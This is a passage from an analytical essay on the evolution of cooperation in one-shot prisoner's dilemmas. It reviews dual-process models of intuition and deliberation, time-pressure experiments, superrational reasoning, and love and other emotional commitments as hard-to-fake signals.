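A patient mimic gains only if it knows which game will have no later consequences. Finding that out takes time and attention, and an agent that doesn't check may cooperate out of habit with someone it will never meet again. Psychologists who hold a dual-process theory distinguish intuition, which is quick and takes little effort but is inflexible, from deliberation, which is slower and takes more effort but can respond to the details of a situation. *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Bear and Rand, 2016) uses a model to test which of the two selection favours in agents that play prisoner's dilemmas.

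### A model of habit and deliberation

Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, set out this model before extending it. Agents meet at random. With probability *p* their game has future consequences, because they will meet again or because others will hear what they did. Otherwise it is one-shot. Cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives the other player *b*. In the main example *b* is 4 and *c* is 1, which gives these payoffs:

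| Moves | Your payoff if the game is one-shot | Your payoff if it is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Only you cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Only you defect | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the payoffs in a simplified repeated dilemma. In *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, Mosleh and Rand (2018) interpret these as average payoffs per round of an endless game, in which cooperating means playing tit for tat. A defector exploits a tit-for-tat player only in the first round, which does not affect the average over endless rounds. So cooperating in this game is the better move if the other player cooperates too.

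An agent that acts on intuition can't tell which kind of game it is in, so it has one response for both. An agent that deliberates finds out and can choose a different move for each. Deliberating reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that varies from game to game and is equally likely to be anything between 0 and *d*, which is 1 in the example. This reduction represents lost time and whatever else the agent could have done with its attention. Each agent has a limit, *h*, and deliberates only when the reduction is no larger than that, so it deliberates in a share *h*/*d* of its games. Selection acts on this limit, on the intuitive response, and on the two responses an agent gives after deliberating.

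### When does deliberating pay?

Suppose that everyone cooperates by intuition. Deliberating gains an agent nothing in a repeated game, because it would have cooperated anyway. In a one-shot game it saves *c* by letting the agent defect. The average saving is *c*(1 − *p*), so selection sets the limit at

*h* = *c*(1 − *p*)

If 60 per cent of games are repeated, *h* is 0.4, so the agents deliberate 40 per cent of the time and cooperate in the other 60 per cent of their one-shot games.

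The habit of cooperating must also do better than a habit of defecting. Among others who share it, a player with this habit gains *b* − *c* in each repeated game and loses *c* in each one-shot game. Doing better than defecting therefore requires *p*(*b* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*. With the payoffs above, more than a quarter of games must be repeated.

Suppose that everyone defects by intuition. Deliberating can then help an agent only if it reveals that the game is repeated, and if the other player has also deliberated and is about to cooperate. If *p* is 0.2 and the others deliberate half the time, deliberating gains 3 points in one game out of ten, or 0.3 on average. An agent should therefore deliberate in only 30 per cent of games. Once everyone does that, the average gain drops to 0.18, and it keeps falling until nobody deliberates.

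The model therefore has two stable outcomes. Intuitive defectors always defect and never deliberate, and they are stable whatever *p* is. Dual-process cooperators cooperate by intuition but defect when they deliberate and find that the game is one-shot, and they are stable when *p* is above *c*/*b*. When both are stable, Bear and colleagues treat selection as favouring whichever type scores more in a population divided equally between them. Working through the payoffs, dual-process cooperators score more if

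*p*(*b* − *c*) + *c*²(1 − *p*)²/*d* > 2*c*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a dual-process cooperator meets one agent of each type. The first term is what it gains from its own kind in repeated games. The right-hand side is what it would lose by cooperating in every one-shot game. The second term is how much of that loss it avoids by deliberating, minus the payoff it gives up to deliberate. With the example's numbers, the switch comes at a *p* of about 0.3.

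Neither outcome includes an agent that deliberates, learns that the game is one-shot and cooperates anyway. Such an agent would give up some of its payoff to get information that it didn't use.

Deliberation can also leave the whole population worse off. When *p* is 0.6, agents that always cooperate without thinking get 3 points per game. The first agent to deliberate up to the limit of 0.4 gets 3.08, so its type spreads. Once every agent deliberates this much, the average falls to 2.44, because each agent defects in two out of five one-shot games and loses points by deliberating.

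### Higher stakes and less time

Multiplying every payoff by the same number did not change the correlation that superrational agents need or the assortment that selection requires. But it matters here, because thinking reduces an agent's payoff by the same amount whether the stakes are large or small. The table keeps *p* at 0.6 and *d* at 1.

| Payoffs multiplied by | Limit on the cost of deliberating | Share of games in which agents deliberate | Cooperation in one-shot games |
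|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80% | 20% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The limit depends on *c*, the amount an agent would lose by cooperating. Raising *b* alone doesn't change it, because deliberating saves the agent only *c*.

The model gives every game the same stakes, but real agents can often tell at a glance whether the stakes are high. They would do best to cooperate by habit when the stakes are low and stop to think when they are high. Their cooperation in ordinary encounters would then be a poor guide to what they would do in an important one, even if they had never planned to deceive anyone.

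At 2.5 times the original payoffs, agents always deliberate instead of using their intuitive response. Their habit of cooperating, a kind of cooperative override, becomes unnecessary, but nothing replaces it in one-shot games.

Shortage of time has the opposite effect. If agents are so hurried that deliberating can reduce their payoff by up to 10 instead of 1, they still deliberate only when the reduction is below 0.4. That now happens in only 4 per cent of games, so dual-process cooperators cooperate in 96 per cent of their one-shot dilemmas. Because they can seldom think first to avoid being exploited, selection now favours them only if *p* is above about 0.39, compared with 0.3 before. Haste therefore increases one-shot cooperation among agents that mostly deal with each other repeatedly, but can prevent it altogether among agents that don't.

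### Thinking that leads to cooperation

Bear and Rand concluded that selection never favours agents for whom deliberation increases cooperation. In *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation*, Jagau and van Veelen (2017) show that this depends on how the payoff lost by deliberating is distributed. With other distributions, selection can also favour dual-process defectors, which defect by intuition and cooperate when deliberation tells them that the game is repeated. According to an abstract from the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, allow this.

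An example with only two possible costs shows why the distribution matters. Suppose that the cost of deliberating is 0.1 points nine times out of ten and 5 points the rest of the time, and that *p* is 0.2. If the others deliberate only when the cost is 0.1, deliberating gains an intuitive defector 3 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.54 points. That is well above 0.1 and well below 5, so it should deliberate exactly as often as they do, and the population doesn't start to slide towards never deliberating, as it does when all costs are equally likely. The agent also shouldn't cooperate when the cost is 5, because that would gain 0.54 points in repeated games and lose 0.8 in one-shot games.

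In a population like this, agents who deliberate are more cooperative than those who act on intuition, but they cooperate only after discovering that the game is repeated. Jagau and van Veelen's result is a good reason to doubt that evolution must have made intuition more cooperative than deliberation. It does not support the case for cooperation in a dilemma that the players know to be one-shot.

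The seminar abstract describes two further changes to the model. If agents play out the repeated game round by round, some of them don't deliberate and instead wait to see whether there is a second round. If agents can observe whether the other player deliberates, they may have a strategic reason not to deliberate.

### Mistakes in deliberation, and cues that intuition can use

Bear and colleagues relax a different assumption, that deliberation always gives the right answer. Suppose it identifies the game correctly 90 per cent of the time. An agent that mistakes a one-shot game for a repeated one cooperates needlessly, as it would have done without thinking. The opposite mistake is worse, because the agent defects and loses the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

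When *p* is 0.6, this lowers the most payoff that a dual-process cooperator should give up to deliberate from 0.4 to about 0.18. When *p* is above 0.75, deliberating does more harm than good even if the agent gives up nothing to do it, so selection favours agents that always cooperate and never deliberate. The benefit *b* now matters too, since a larger *b* makes defecting by mistake more harmful. Raising *b* from 4 to 6 reduces the limit from about 0.18 to about 0.06, and cooperation in one-shot games rises from roughly 83 to 94 per cent. This could help explain why more people cooperated in Charness and colleagues' experiment when mutual cooperation paid better, though several other motives could as well.

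Intuition may also be more sensitive to the situation than the basic model assumes. People quickly notice cues, such as an accent or a familiar face, that help them predict whether they will meet someone again. If these cues are reliable enough, Bear and colleagues find a third stable type that follows them when acting on intuition and sometimes deliberates to check. For this type, deliberation reduces cooperation in one-shot games and increases it in repeated ones.

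When repeated games are common, however, selection favours agents that ignore even fairly good cues. Suppose that *p* is 0.6 and intuition is right three times out of four. When it suggests a game is one-shot, there is still a one in three chance that the game is repeated. Cooperating with a cooperator gains 3 points if the game is repeated and loses 1 if it is one-shot, so cooperating is better on average. An agent can therefore cooperate with people it probably won't see again without being confused or especially kind.

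### Deliberation among neighbours

In all these models, agents meet at random. Mosleh and Rand instead placed 100 agents on networks where each plays only with its neighbours. An agent that changes its strategy usually copies a successful neighbour, so cooperators form clusters. With fewer neighbours per agent, dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of *p* and deliberated less. Results were similar on four kinds of network.

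Assortment explains both effects. Let *r* be the assortment, as before. If a type starts to defect more often in one-shot games, each of its members saves *c* but is also more likely to meet a defector of its own type, which costs it *rb* on average. The limit on deliberation becomes

*h* = (1 − *p*)(*c* − *rb*)

With *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 0.1, it falls from 0.4 to 0.24. It falls to zero when *r* reaches *c*/*b*, the threshold in Hamilton's rule, because defecting in a one-shot game then no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating. Mosleh and Rand report that selection favours cooperation at every value of *p* if agents have fewer than *b*/*c* neighbours, which is four in their simulations. They also find that agents that have deliberated and know the game is one-shot cooperate more on sparse networks. So selection can favour deliberate cooperation in a one-shot dilemma, but only with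 assortment.

This result can depend on how agents learn. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023) kept Mosleh and Rand's model but had each agent repeat whatever had given it the highest payoff, instead of copying its neighbours. Having fewer neighbours now made cooperation harder to establish. Agents with two neighbours switched to intuitive cooperation only when more than half of games were repeated. When almost all games were one-shot, agents cooperated by intuition about 10 per cent of the time, however many neighbours they had.

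Mastrandrea and colleagues do not identify the reason. A likely one is that an agent learning from its own results compares cooperating and defecting against the same neighbours, and defecting against them in a one-shot game always gives a higher payoff. Clustering helps a cooperative type spread because its members live near each other, but it doesn't make cooperation look better to an individual that tries both moves.

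Letting players announce that they intend to cooperate doesn't help much either. In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, a 2025 dual-process model, such announcements can't sustain cooperation in one-shot games between randomly matched agents, but they can on some networks. Agents also need to be able to think about what they hear without losing too much of their payoff. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) finds that if reasoning reduces payoffs too much, the only types left are those that always cooperate and those that always defect.

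### Does the model leave out altruism?

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that Bear and Rand's model can't account for truly altruistic people, who would cooperate in a one-shot game even after thinking about it. In the model, such agents do worse than those that sometimes defect, so they die out. Myrseth and Wollbrant consider altruism so well established in humans that a model in which it can't survive is unsuitable for explaining human cooperation.

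In their *Reply to Myrseth and Wollbrant* (2016), Bear and Rand call this claim false. They define altruism as cooperating even in one-shot games, which dual-process cooperators often do. The dispute is partly about this definition. The model produces plenty of altruism in Bear and Rand's sense, but the basic version eliminates altruism if the word means being willing to cooperate at a loss after recognising that nothing will come back.

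Selection may act very slowly against agents that always cooperate without deliberating. When *p* is 0.6, such an agent scores only 0.08 points per game less than the dual-process cooperators around it, and when *p* is 0.9, only 0.005 less. These agents even win if deliberation is unreliable enough, or if they have few enough neighbours. Myrseth and Wollbrant are therefore right about the original model, but their objection doesn't apply to every model of this kind. It also leaves open what a cooperative intuition feels like to the agent, who could act from real sympathy even if the habit spread because it usually benefited those who had it.

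### What would a superrational agent do after thinking?

A superrational agent has a different reason to cooperate after learning that a game is one-shot. Dual-process models let agents cooperate at that point, but selection disfavours doing so when players are paired at random. These models don't test Hofstadter's argument, though, because they treat the other player's move as independent of the agent's own reasoning.

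They come closest in a model from Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario's *Assortativity in cognition* (2023), where agents who deliberate are more likely to meet others who are deliberating. This could happen because both players face the same deadline or an equally complicated problem. The researchers simulated 500 agents who remembered what each move had earned them. The more often paired players used the same process, the more the agents cooperated by intuition.

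This is because agents in mixed pairs learn not to cooperate. When a deliberating agent meets an intuitive cooperator in a one-shot game, it gets 4 for defecting and the cooperator gets −1. Two deliberating agents each get 0 for defecting in one-shot games and 3 for cooperating in repeated ones, so their experience favours cooperation and their intuition comes to favour it too.

Yet Bilancini and colleagues' agents always defect when they deliberate in a one-shot game, even if the other player is certain to be deliberating too. A superrational agent would notice that both players were working through the same problem. Suppose that any two agents who deliberate reach the same decision, and that agents who don't deliberate cooperate by intuition. If you are deliberating and the other player has an independent 40 per cent chance of doing so, they are certain to cooperate if you do and 60 per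 cent likely to cooperate if you don't. Cooperating is worth 3 to you and defecting 2.4. The decision correlation is 0.4, above the threshold of *c*/*b*, or 0.25.

If the other player deliberates only 20 per cent of the time, defecting is worth 3.2 and is the better choice. A superrational agent therefore has less reason to cooperate with someone who is too hurried to think, even though that person will almost certainly cooperate. The correlation is higher if the players' deliberation is linked, as in Bilancini and colleagues' model. If both players are bound to use the same process one time in ten, the correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and cooperating becomes the better choice again.

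An agent that will cooperate whether or not it deliberates has no reason to spend effort deliberating. Superrational agents of this kind would therefore cooperate out of habit. But if none of them deliberated, one that happened to do so would learn nothing about the others from its own choice, and it would defect. They could avoid this problem if they also learned something useful by deliberating, such as whether the other player was superrational.

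Under selection, superrational agents that meet others at random still lose to defectors. An ordinary dual-process cooperator defects when it deliberates in a one-shot game, which saves it 1 point, so it outscores a superrational agent that deliberates as often but cooperates.

### Cooperation from too little thought

Hurried agents might cooperate in a one-shot dilemma even without a habit of cooperating. *A Resource-Rational Mechanistic Approach to One-shot Non-cooperative Games* (Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues, 2019) models a selfish player who wants the highest expected payoff but has limited capacity to work it out. The model is resource-rational, meaning that it describes the best use of limited thinking. The player assumes that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, and decides by imagining a few possible outcomes rather than weighing them all.

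In each sample, the player imagines one result of cooperating, which pays 3 or 0, and one result of defecting, which pays 5 or 1. Cooperating looks better in only one of the four possible combinations, when the player compares 3 with 1. A player who drew a single combination at random would therefore cooperate a quarter of the time. Nobandegani and colleagues' player is more likely to imagine large differences and values each extra point slightly less than the last, which lowers the rate to about 21 per cent under their formula. The rate falls further as the number of samples grows.

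Cooperation looks better to the sampling player only when it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, as a superrational player does. But the sampling player makes this comparison by chance, when it happens to imagine the other player cooperating as it considers cooperation and defecting as it considers defection. It would stop cooperating if it had more time to think, whereas a superrational player would still cooperate with unlimited time.

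The two explanations can be hard to distinguish by observing behaviour. In an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, people cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16 per cent when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they didn't know. If people responded only to the payoffs, the rate under uncertainty should lie between the other two.

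Nobandegani and colleagues' player behaves in a similar way, because once it knows the other's move it has little left to imagine wrongly. An evidential reasoner would too, because its own choice is no longer evidence about a move it already knows. In one typical game from the experiment, with payoffs of 85, 75, 30 and 25, such a reasoner would need a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.18 between the two players' choices to cooperate when it doesn't know the other's move. So these results don't show that people were merely short of thinking time.

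The sampling model also predicts how cooperation changes with the payoffs. Across eleven games from another experiment, by Engel and Zhurakhovska, it explains 98 per cent of the variation in people's cooperation, but not its level. The model's rates stay below about 30 per cent, while people's rise above 60, so most of the cooperation must have some other source.

The evidence on intelligence is also mixed. Nobandegani and colleagues assume that more intelligent people take more samples, which fits a study by Kanazawa and Fontaine in which more intelligent people cooperated less. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, however, people with higher test scores cooperated slightly more.

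Selection would probably not preserve this sort of cooperation if careful thought took little effort. With the usual payoffs, a player that cooperates by mistake 21 per cent of the time loses between 0.21 and 0.42 points per game, depending on how many others cooperate. An agent that avoided the mistake by thinking longer would leave more copies if the extra thought reduced its score by less than that. Higher stakes make the extra thought more worthwhile.

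### Do people cooperate more when they have to hurry?

Rand and his colleagues explain human behaviour with the social heuristics hypothesis. People learn in daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, so it becomes their intuitive response, and they carry it into one-shot games unless they stop to think. If this is right, putting people under time pressure should make them cooperate more.

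In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that participants in an anonymous four-person game, who could keep their money or contribute to a common project, contributed more when they had to decide quickly than when they had to wait. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 such studies with 17,647 participants and found no sign of publication bias in three tests. According to Bear and colleagues' summary, deliberation reduced cooperation in games where defecting always paid more and had no effect where cooperating could pay, which is the pattern their dual-process cooperators show.

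The *Registered Replication Report* (2017) tested the 2012 finding by combining 21 separate repetitions of the experiment, using methods the researchers had fixed in advance. Among people who obeyed the time limits, contributions were 10.37 percentage points higher under time pressure. The original researchers, who also counted only these people, found a difference of 15.31 points. But when the replication researchers also analysed everyone they had assigned to each condition, they concluded that the results were consistent with selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure.

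Selection bias is a serious worry here because, as Mosleh and Rand note, 66 per cent of the participants under time pressure failed to answer in time. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 60 per cent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and contribute 40 per cent, and that time pressure changes nobody's decision. If you discard the slow half from the time-pressure group only, that group's average is 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the other group, even though the pressure had no effect.

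The high failure rate could also hide a real effect, since time pressure can't have much effect on people who ignore it. Mosleh and Rand cite a later preregistered study that solved this problem and again found more cooperation under time pressure. The full title of *Is intuition really cooperative?* also states that improved tests support the hypothesis. By contrast, *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports less cooperation when people had to do a second mental task while playing, though its players could also punish each other, which changes the game.

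Capraro's (2024) more recent review and meta-analysis, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, covers honesty, altruism and other behaviour as well as cooperation. He concludes that intuition mainly serves self-preservation, leading people to avoid being harmed, to avoid harming others, especially when this would put themselves at risk, and to dislike ending up with less than others. In a prisoner's dilemma, the dislike of ending up with less would favour defection, because a lone cooperator always ends up behind. Overall, the experiments don't establish that hurrying people makes them more cooperative, and any effect probably depends on the game and on how the researchers apply the time pressure.

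The amount of time pressure may matter too. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. It suggests that cooperation might rise and then fall as people have more time. To apply a cooperative habit to an unfamiliar game, people have to notice that the game resembles something familiar, which takes a little thought. With slightly more time, they act on the habit, and with more still, they may realise that they would do better by defecting. This is speculative, but it would mean that agents with almost no time can't rely on habit either.

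These experiments weren't a good test of whether many people reason superrationally. If many did, they might cooperate more after deliberating, since the argument takes some working out. But suppose each dollar in a four-person common project doubles and is then shared equally. Giving a dollar costs you 50 cents, and you gain $1.50 if the other three each give one, so you would need a correlation of one third between your choice and theirs to break even. Anonymous strangers have little reason to believe their choices are so closely connected, so a superrational player who thought carefully might well keep the money.

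## Can love or another hard-to-fake commitment do the same work?

Strangers have little evidence about how each other reasons, but two people who love each other may not need any. Love can be seen as an override that locks a person into being agreeable towards one particular partner, and it has signs that the partner can recognise and that are very hard to fake. If two people love each other and both can tell, they can safely cooperate in a high-stakes prisoner's dilemma, even if neither could have reasoned their way to cooperating.

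Even if love can secure cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, superrational reasoning may not be able to replace it, because reasoning may be too slow or the partners too different. It would take a separate argument to show that the best designs for decentralised agents that must decide quickly and aim to copy themselves would rely on superrational reasoning. If they did, love would be unnecessary and might never arise.

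### What love has to do

Love protects a player from exploitation only if it depends on the other player loving them back. Otherwise, with the usual payoffs, anyone who cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator will also cooperate with a defector, and get 0.

Wanting to match the other player's choice isn't quite enough to ensure cooperation either. Two people with this wish would be equally content if both cooperated or both defected, so each would need to be confident about what the other expected. People who care enough about each other don't have this problem, because each prefers to cooperate whatever the other does.

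Friends and lovers often face a slightly different game. Suppose two friends each have an even chance of good luck, worth 3 points, or bad luck, worth nothing. If only one is lucky, the lucky friend can help the other, leaving each with 2 points. Friends who always help each other average 1.75 points, and friends who never help average 1.5. If only one is willing to help, the helper averages 1.25 and the other averages 2. When the friends choose their policies in advance, they are playing a prisoner's dilemma.

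Repeated dealings may not solve this dilemma, even for people who see each other every day. Small favours come up all the time, but the chance to save a friend's life may come only once, and the friend may never be able to return the help. People who help in such cases often say "you would have done the same for me", which is a claim about the friend's commitment rather than their past actions.

### Why it can pay to blush

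The economist Robert Frank developed the best-known theory of emotions as commitments. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he points out that a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage when others must decide whether to trust you. He models which tastes would help people bind themselves to actions they will later find unattractive. He expanded the theory in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*.

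Suppose you have €3 and can keep it or send it to me. If you send it, it doubles to €6, and I decide how much to return. If I care only about money, I will return nothing, so you keep your €3 and I get nothing. But if you can see that I would feel terrible about cheating you and would return €4, you should send the money. You end up with €4 and I end up with €2. I therefore earn more by being the sort of person who returns the money, even though returning it lowers my payoff once you have sent it.

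The commitment can help its owner by changing how an existing partner behaves, as it does here, or by leading people to choose its owner as a partner. Either way, other people have to notice it, since a hidden conscience would only lose me €4.

This argument also applies to hostile emotions such as anger. Suppose I offer you a share of €4, and neither of us gets anything if you refuse. If I know that you would angrily refuse anything less than €2, I will offer you €2 instead of €1 or nothing. Your anger gets you a larger share but doesn't increase the total. A gangster who destroys businesses that won't pay for protection benefits from the same kind of commitment. So evidence that people can commit themselves is not, by itself, evidence that they can commit to cooperating.

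### Why some defectors would remain

Frank's theory also has to explain why dishonest people still exist. In *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank notes that if defectors could cheat only each other, they would get very low payoffs, much lower than those of honest people. His explanation is that finding out who is honest takes effort, and people stop making that effort when nearly everyone is honest.

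Suppose cooperators can inspect potential partners and pair up with each other, but inspecting lowers their payoff by 0.5. With the usual payoffs, a cooperator who inspects gets 2.5. One who accepts a random partner gets 3 if that partner cooperates and 0 otherwise, which averages more than 2.5 once cooperators make up more than five sixths of the population. Cooperators then stop inspecting. Defectors, who had been getting 1 from playing each other, can now get 5 by playing cooperators, so they become more common until inspection is worthwhile again. The population should settle at around five sixths cooperators, with enough defectors left to keep inspection worthwhile.

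Cooperators do much worse if they can't choose their partners. Inspection then only helps them defect against defectors, which gains them 1 point for each defector they meet. If inspecting still lowers their payoff by 0.5, they should do it only when at least half of the population defects, and the population settles at half cooperators. Cooperators also need to make up more than a quarter of the population to spread. With partner choice, two cooperators who found each other could immediately do better than the defectors around them. Love fits this part of Frank's theory well, because people usually have some choice about whom they love.

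Selection might also adjust the strength of a commitment, instead of producing a mix of people with and without one. *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs* models partners who promise a certain level of effort and feel bad if they do less. If people can see their partner's aversion to breaking promises often enough, the only stable population is one in which everyone has the same, intermediate aversion. These people are still willing to reduce their own effort when a partner shirks, which makes shirking unprofitable, whereas people who could never break a promise would be open to exploitation.

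### Gifts and promises

A lover might also prove their commitment with something expensive. Quillien (2020), in *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, studies when this works. In his model, two players each decide whether to stay in a relationship or leave. Staying together is worth between 0 and 1 to each player, with every value equally likely, and neither knows the other's value. A player who leaves gets a fixed amount, while one who stays when the other leaves gets nothing.

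Distrust can destroy the relationship even when both partners would gain from it. Suppose walking away is worth 0.3. If everyone who valued the relationship at more than 0.3 stayed, 70 per cent would stay. But with a 30 per cent risk of being abandoned, staying is worthwhile only for those who value the relationship at more than 0.43. If only they stay, the risk rises to 43 per cent and the required value to about 0.53, and both keep rising until nobody stays. Quillien shows that this happens whenever walking away is worth more than a quarter of the highest possible value of the relationship.

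Gifts can stop the collapse. Suppose each player can first give a gift that lowers their own payoff by 0.01. In one stable convention, players give a gift if they value the relationship at more than about 0.31, and stay only if they also receive one. Under this convention, almost everyone who could gain from the relationship stays in it, provided they meet someone similar. Quillien finds one other stable convention, in which a gift means the giver will stay whether or not they receive anything.

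The gifts are a reliable signal because someone who plans to leave has no reason to send one. They will get 0.3 whatever their partner does, so they gain nothing by persuading the partner to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, a defector does gain from persuading the other player to cooperate. With the usual payoffs, the defector gets 5 instead of 1, while two honest players who persuade each other get only 3 each instead of 1. Any gift worth sending for an honest player is therefore also worth sending for a defector. Expensive gifts can show that someone wants to stay with you, but not that they would pass up a single profitable chance to betray you. To show that, a signal has to be harder for a defector to produce than for an honest partner.

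High stakes make this problem worse. Suppose faking love convincingly takes effort worth 20 points. A mimic wouldn't bother for a gain of 4, but would if the payoffs were ten times larger and the gain were 40. So love can make very high-stakes dilemmas safe only if faking it is nearly impossible, or at least takes a great deal of effort. Love does have one advantage over a tag or a secret handshake, which a mimic can learn once and use on everyone. Because a lover commits to one person, a mimic has to repeat most of the effort of faking love for each new victim.

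Promises cost much less than gifts, yet they seem to have some effect. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100 kronor, and the other player then proposed how to divide the money. More people invested when the other player could make a promise, and the promises were generally reliable. Frank suggests that making a promise can create a commitment, so that breaking the promise feels worse than simply being selfish. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* similarly argues that moral norms people experience as demands from outside themselves help cooperators interact with each other because these norms work as commitments.

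### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank's theory requires people to be reasonably good at spotting cooperators, even when defectors are trying to fool them. In 1993, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this with 99 students. Groups of three who hadn't met before talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play each other in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and nothing. Each student chose a move against each of the other two and predicted what each of them would do. The students predicted each other's moves better than chance.

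Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with all the others they knew of, for a total of about 700 participants. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which is the odds that someone predicts cooperation from a cooperator divided by the odds that they predict it from a defector. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are no better than chance. The table shows the data sets that Sparks and colleagues analysed directly, then the combined result for all six studies.

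| Study | Participants | Time spent talking | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six studies | 702 | 10 to 30 minutes | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

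Study 1 had the largest groups, with three or four people in each, and was the only study with no sign of accurate prediction. In study 3, the players would find out each other's moves, so they had more reason to worry about their reputations. Leaving out study 3 lowers the combined odds ratio only slightly, to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues excluded players who openly promised to defect, whose partners always predicted their moves correctly. So people seem to have some ability to detect cooperators, although students who have just talked to each other for half an hour may feel that they could meet again.

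An odds ratio of 2.19 implies only modest accuracy. Suppose 70 per cent of people cooperate, and observers correctly identify 80 per cent of them. With this odds ratio, observers would also mistake about 65 per cent of defectors for cooperators. They would be right 67 per cent of the time overall, which is worse than if they had predicted cooperation every time. If they dealt only with people they expected to cooperate, 74 per cent of their partners would do so, compared with 70 per cent of partners chosen at random. Their predictions of defection would be more useful, since 43 per cent of the people they expected to defect would do so, compared with 30 per cent of people in general.

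This level of accuracy probably wouldn't protect cooperators from selection when partners meet at random. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates with those who look like cooperators and defects against the rest. With the usual payoffs and the same error rates, they would average 2.8 points, but a rare defector would average 3.6. The odds ratio would have to be above about 5 for these cooperators to do better than the defector. With an odds ratio of 2.19, they could still do better if they were much more suspicious. If they trusted only 30 per cent of their fellow cooperators, they would average 1.8 points and the defector 1.7, but they would lose most of the benefit of cooperating.

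Other research on detection is mixed. Ekman (1996) reports in *Why Don't We Catch Liars?* that most people can't tell from someone's demeanour whether they are lying, although most liars make detectable mistakes that observers usually miss. In another experiment, people who saw only a photograph taken beforehand guessed better than chance whether its subject had refused an unfair offer. None of these studies tests love, however. People usually know a spouse or close friend far better than they could know a stranger after half an hour, so they may detect a false commitment more reliably, but a person faking commitment has also had longer to practise.

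### Do detectable cooperators do better?

Biologists call a visible feature that comes with a tendency to help others who have it a "green beard". If cooperators had green beards, they could limit their cooperation to each other, and defectors would die out. Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher discuss this explanation of cooperation in *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005). They agree that people who have made promises face to face can predict each other's moves better than chance, but they attribute this to conditional cooperation, the willingness to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate. They found that selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators, and concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players despite people's ability to predict each other's moves.

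Frank responded in the same issue of the journal with *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005). He defends what he calls the adaptive standard of rationality, which allows a theorist to add tastes such as a conscience to a model of self-interested people, but only if people with those tastes can plausibly still acquire resources in competition with others. Fehr and Fischbacher's finding about earnings directly challenges Frank by this standard. It isn't decisive, because a laboratory experiment that pairs people for a few games leaves out much of what they could gain elsewhere from a good character. Someone with a visible conscience may get a job, a business partner or a spouse that a selfish person wouldn't.

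*The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* defends Frank by separating two parts of his work. The "red-beard" explanation concerns the emotions that govern people's behaviour and the visible signs of those emotions, while the "green-beard" explanation concerns behaviour and its effects on fitness. The distinction is useful because people could have emotions that show on their faces and make them cooperate even if Frank's evolutionary model were wrong. But whether love would survive selection is a question about the green-beard explanation, and separating the two doesn't answer it.

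### How love compares with superrational reasoning

Love and superrational reasoning can produce the same move for very different reasons, so each works in conditions where the other fails.

| | Love or a similar override | Superrational reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Almost none when choosing, but a good deal beforehand to form the commitment and recognise it in the other | Enough to work through the argument, now or in advance |
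| Similarity | The partners can think quite differently | The partners' decisions must be closely correlated |
| Signal | Each must see that the other is committed | Each needs evidence of how the other reasons |
| Mimics | Must fake an attachment to one person | Must fake a way of reasoning |
| Partner who will cooperate regardless | Cooperates | Defects |

Two people who already love each other can cooperate instantly, but strangers who have to act at once have no time to form an attachment or look for one. Love is therefore best suited to people who have known each other for a long time and suddenly face a single important dilemma. Superrational strangers could in principle cooperate at first sight, but only if each had good evidence of how the other reasons, and reasoning may be harder to see than affection.

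In the last row, the two conflict. Suppose Alice loves Bob and will cooperate with him whatever happens. Bob loves her too, but he lets his reasoning overrule his love. He notices that her move doesn't depend on his, so he defects and gets 5. If Alice can foresee this, Bob's love doesn't reassure her. An override makes someone trustworthy only if their reasoning can't switch it off, or if love changes what they want so much that they no longer find defecting attractive.

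If two agents reason alike and know it, they can cooperate without love and lose nothing by always acting on their reasoning. But when one of them meets an agent that reasons differently, always acting on its reasoning prevents it from making a commitment that the other could trust. This is a problem for the hope that well-designed agents would never override their superrationality.

### When would agents lose the override?

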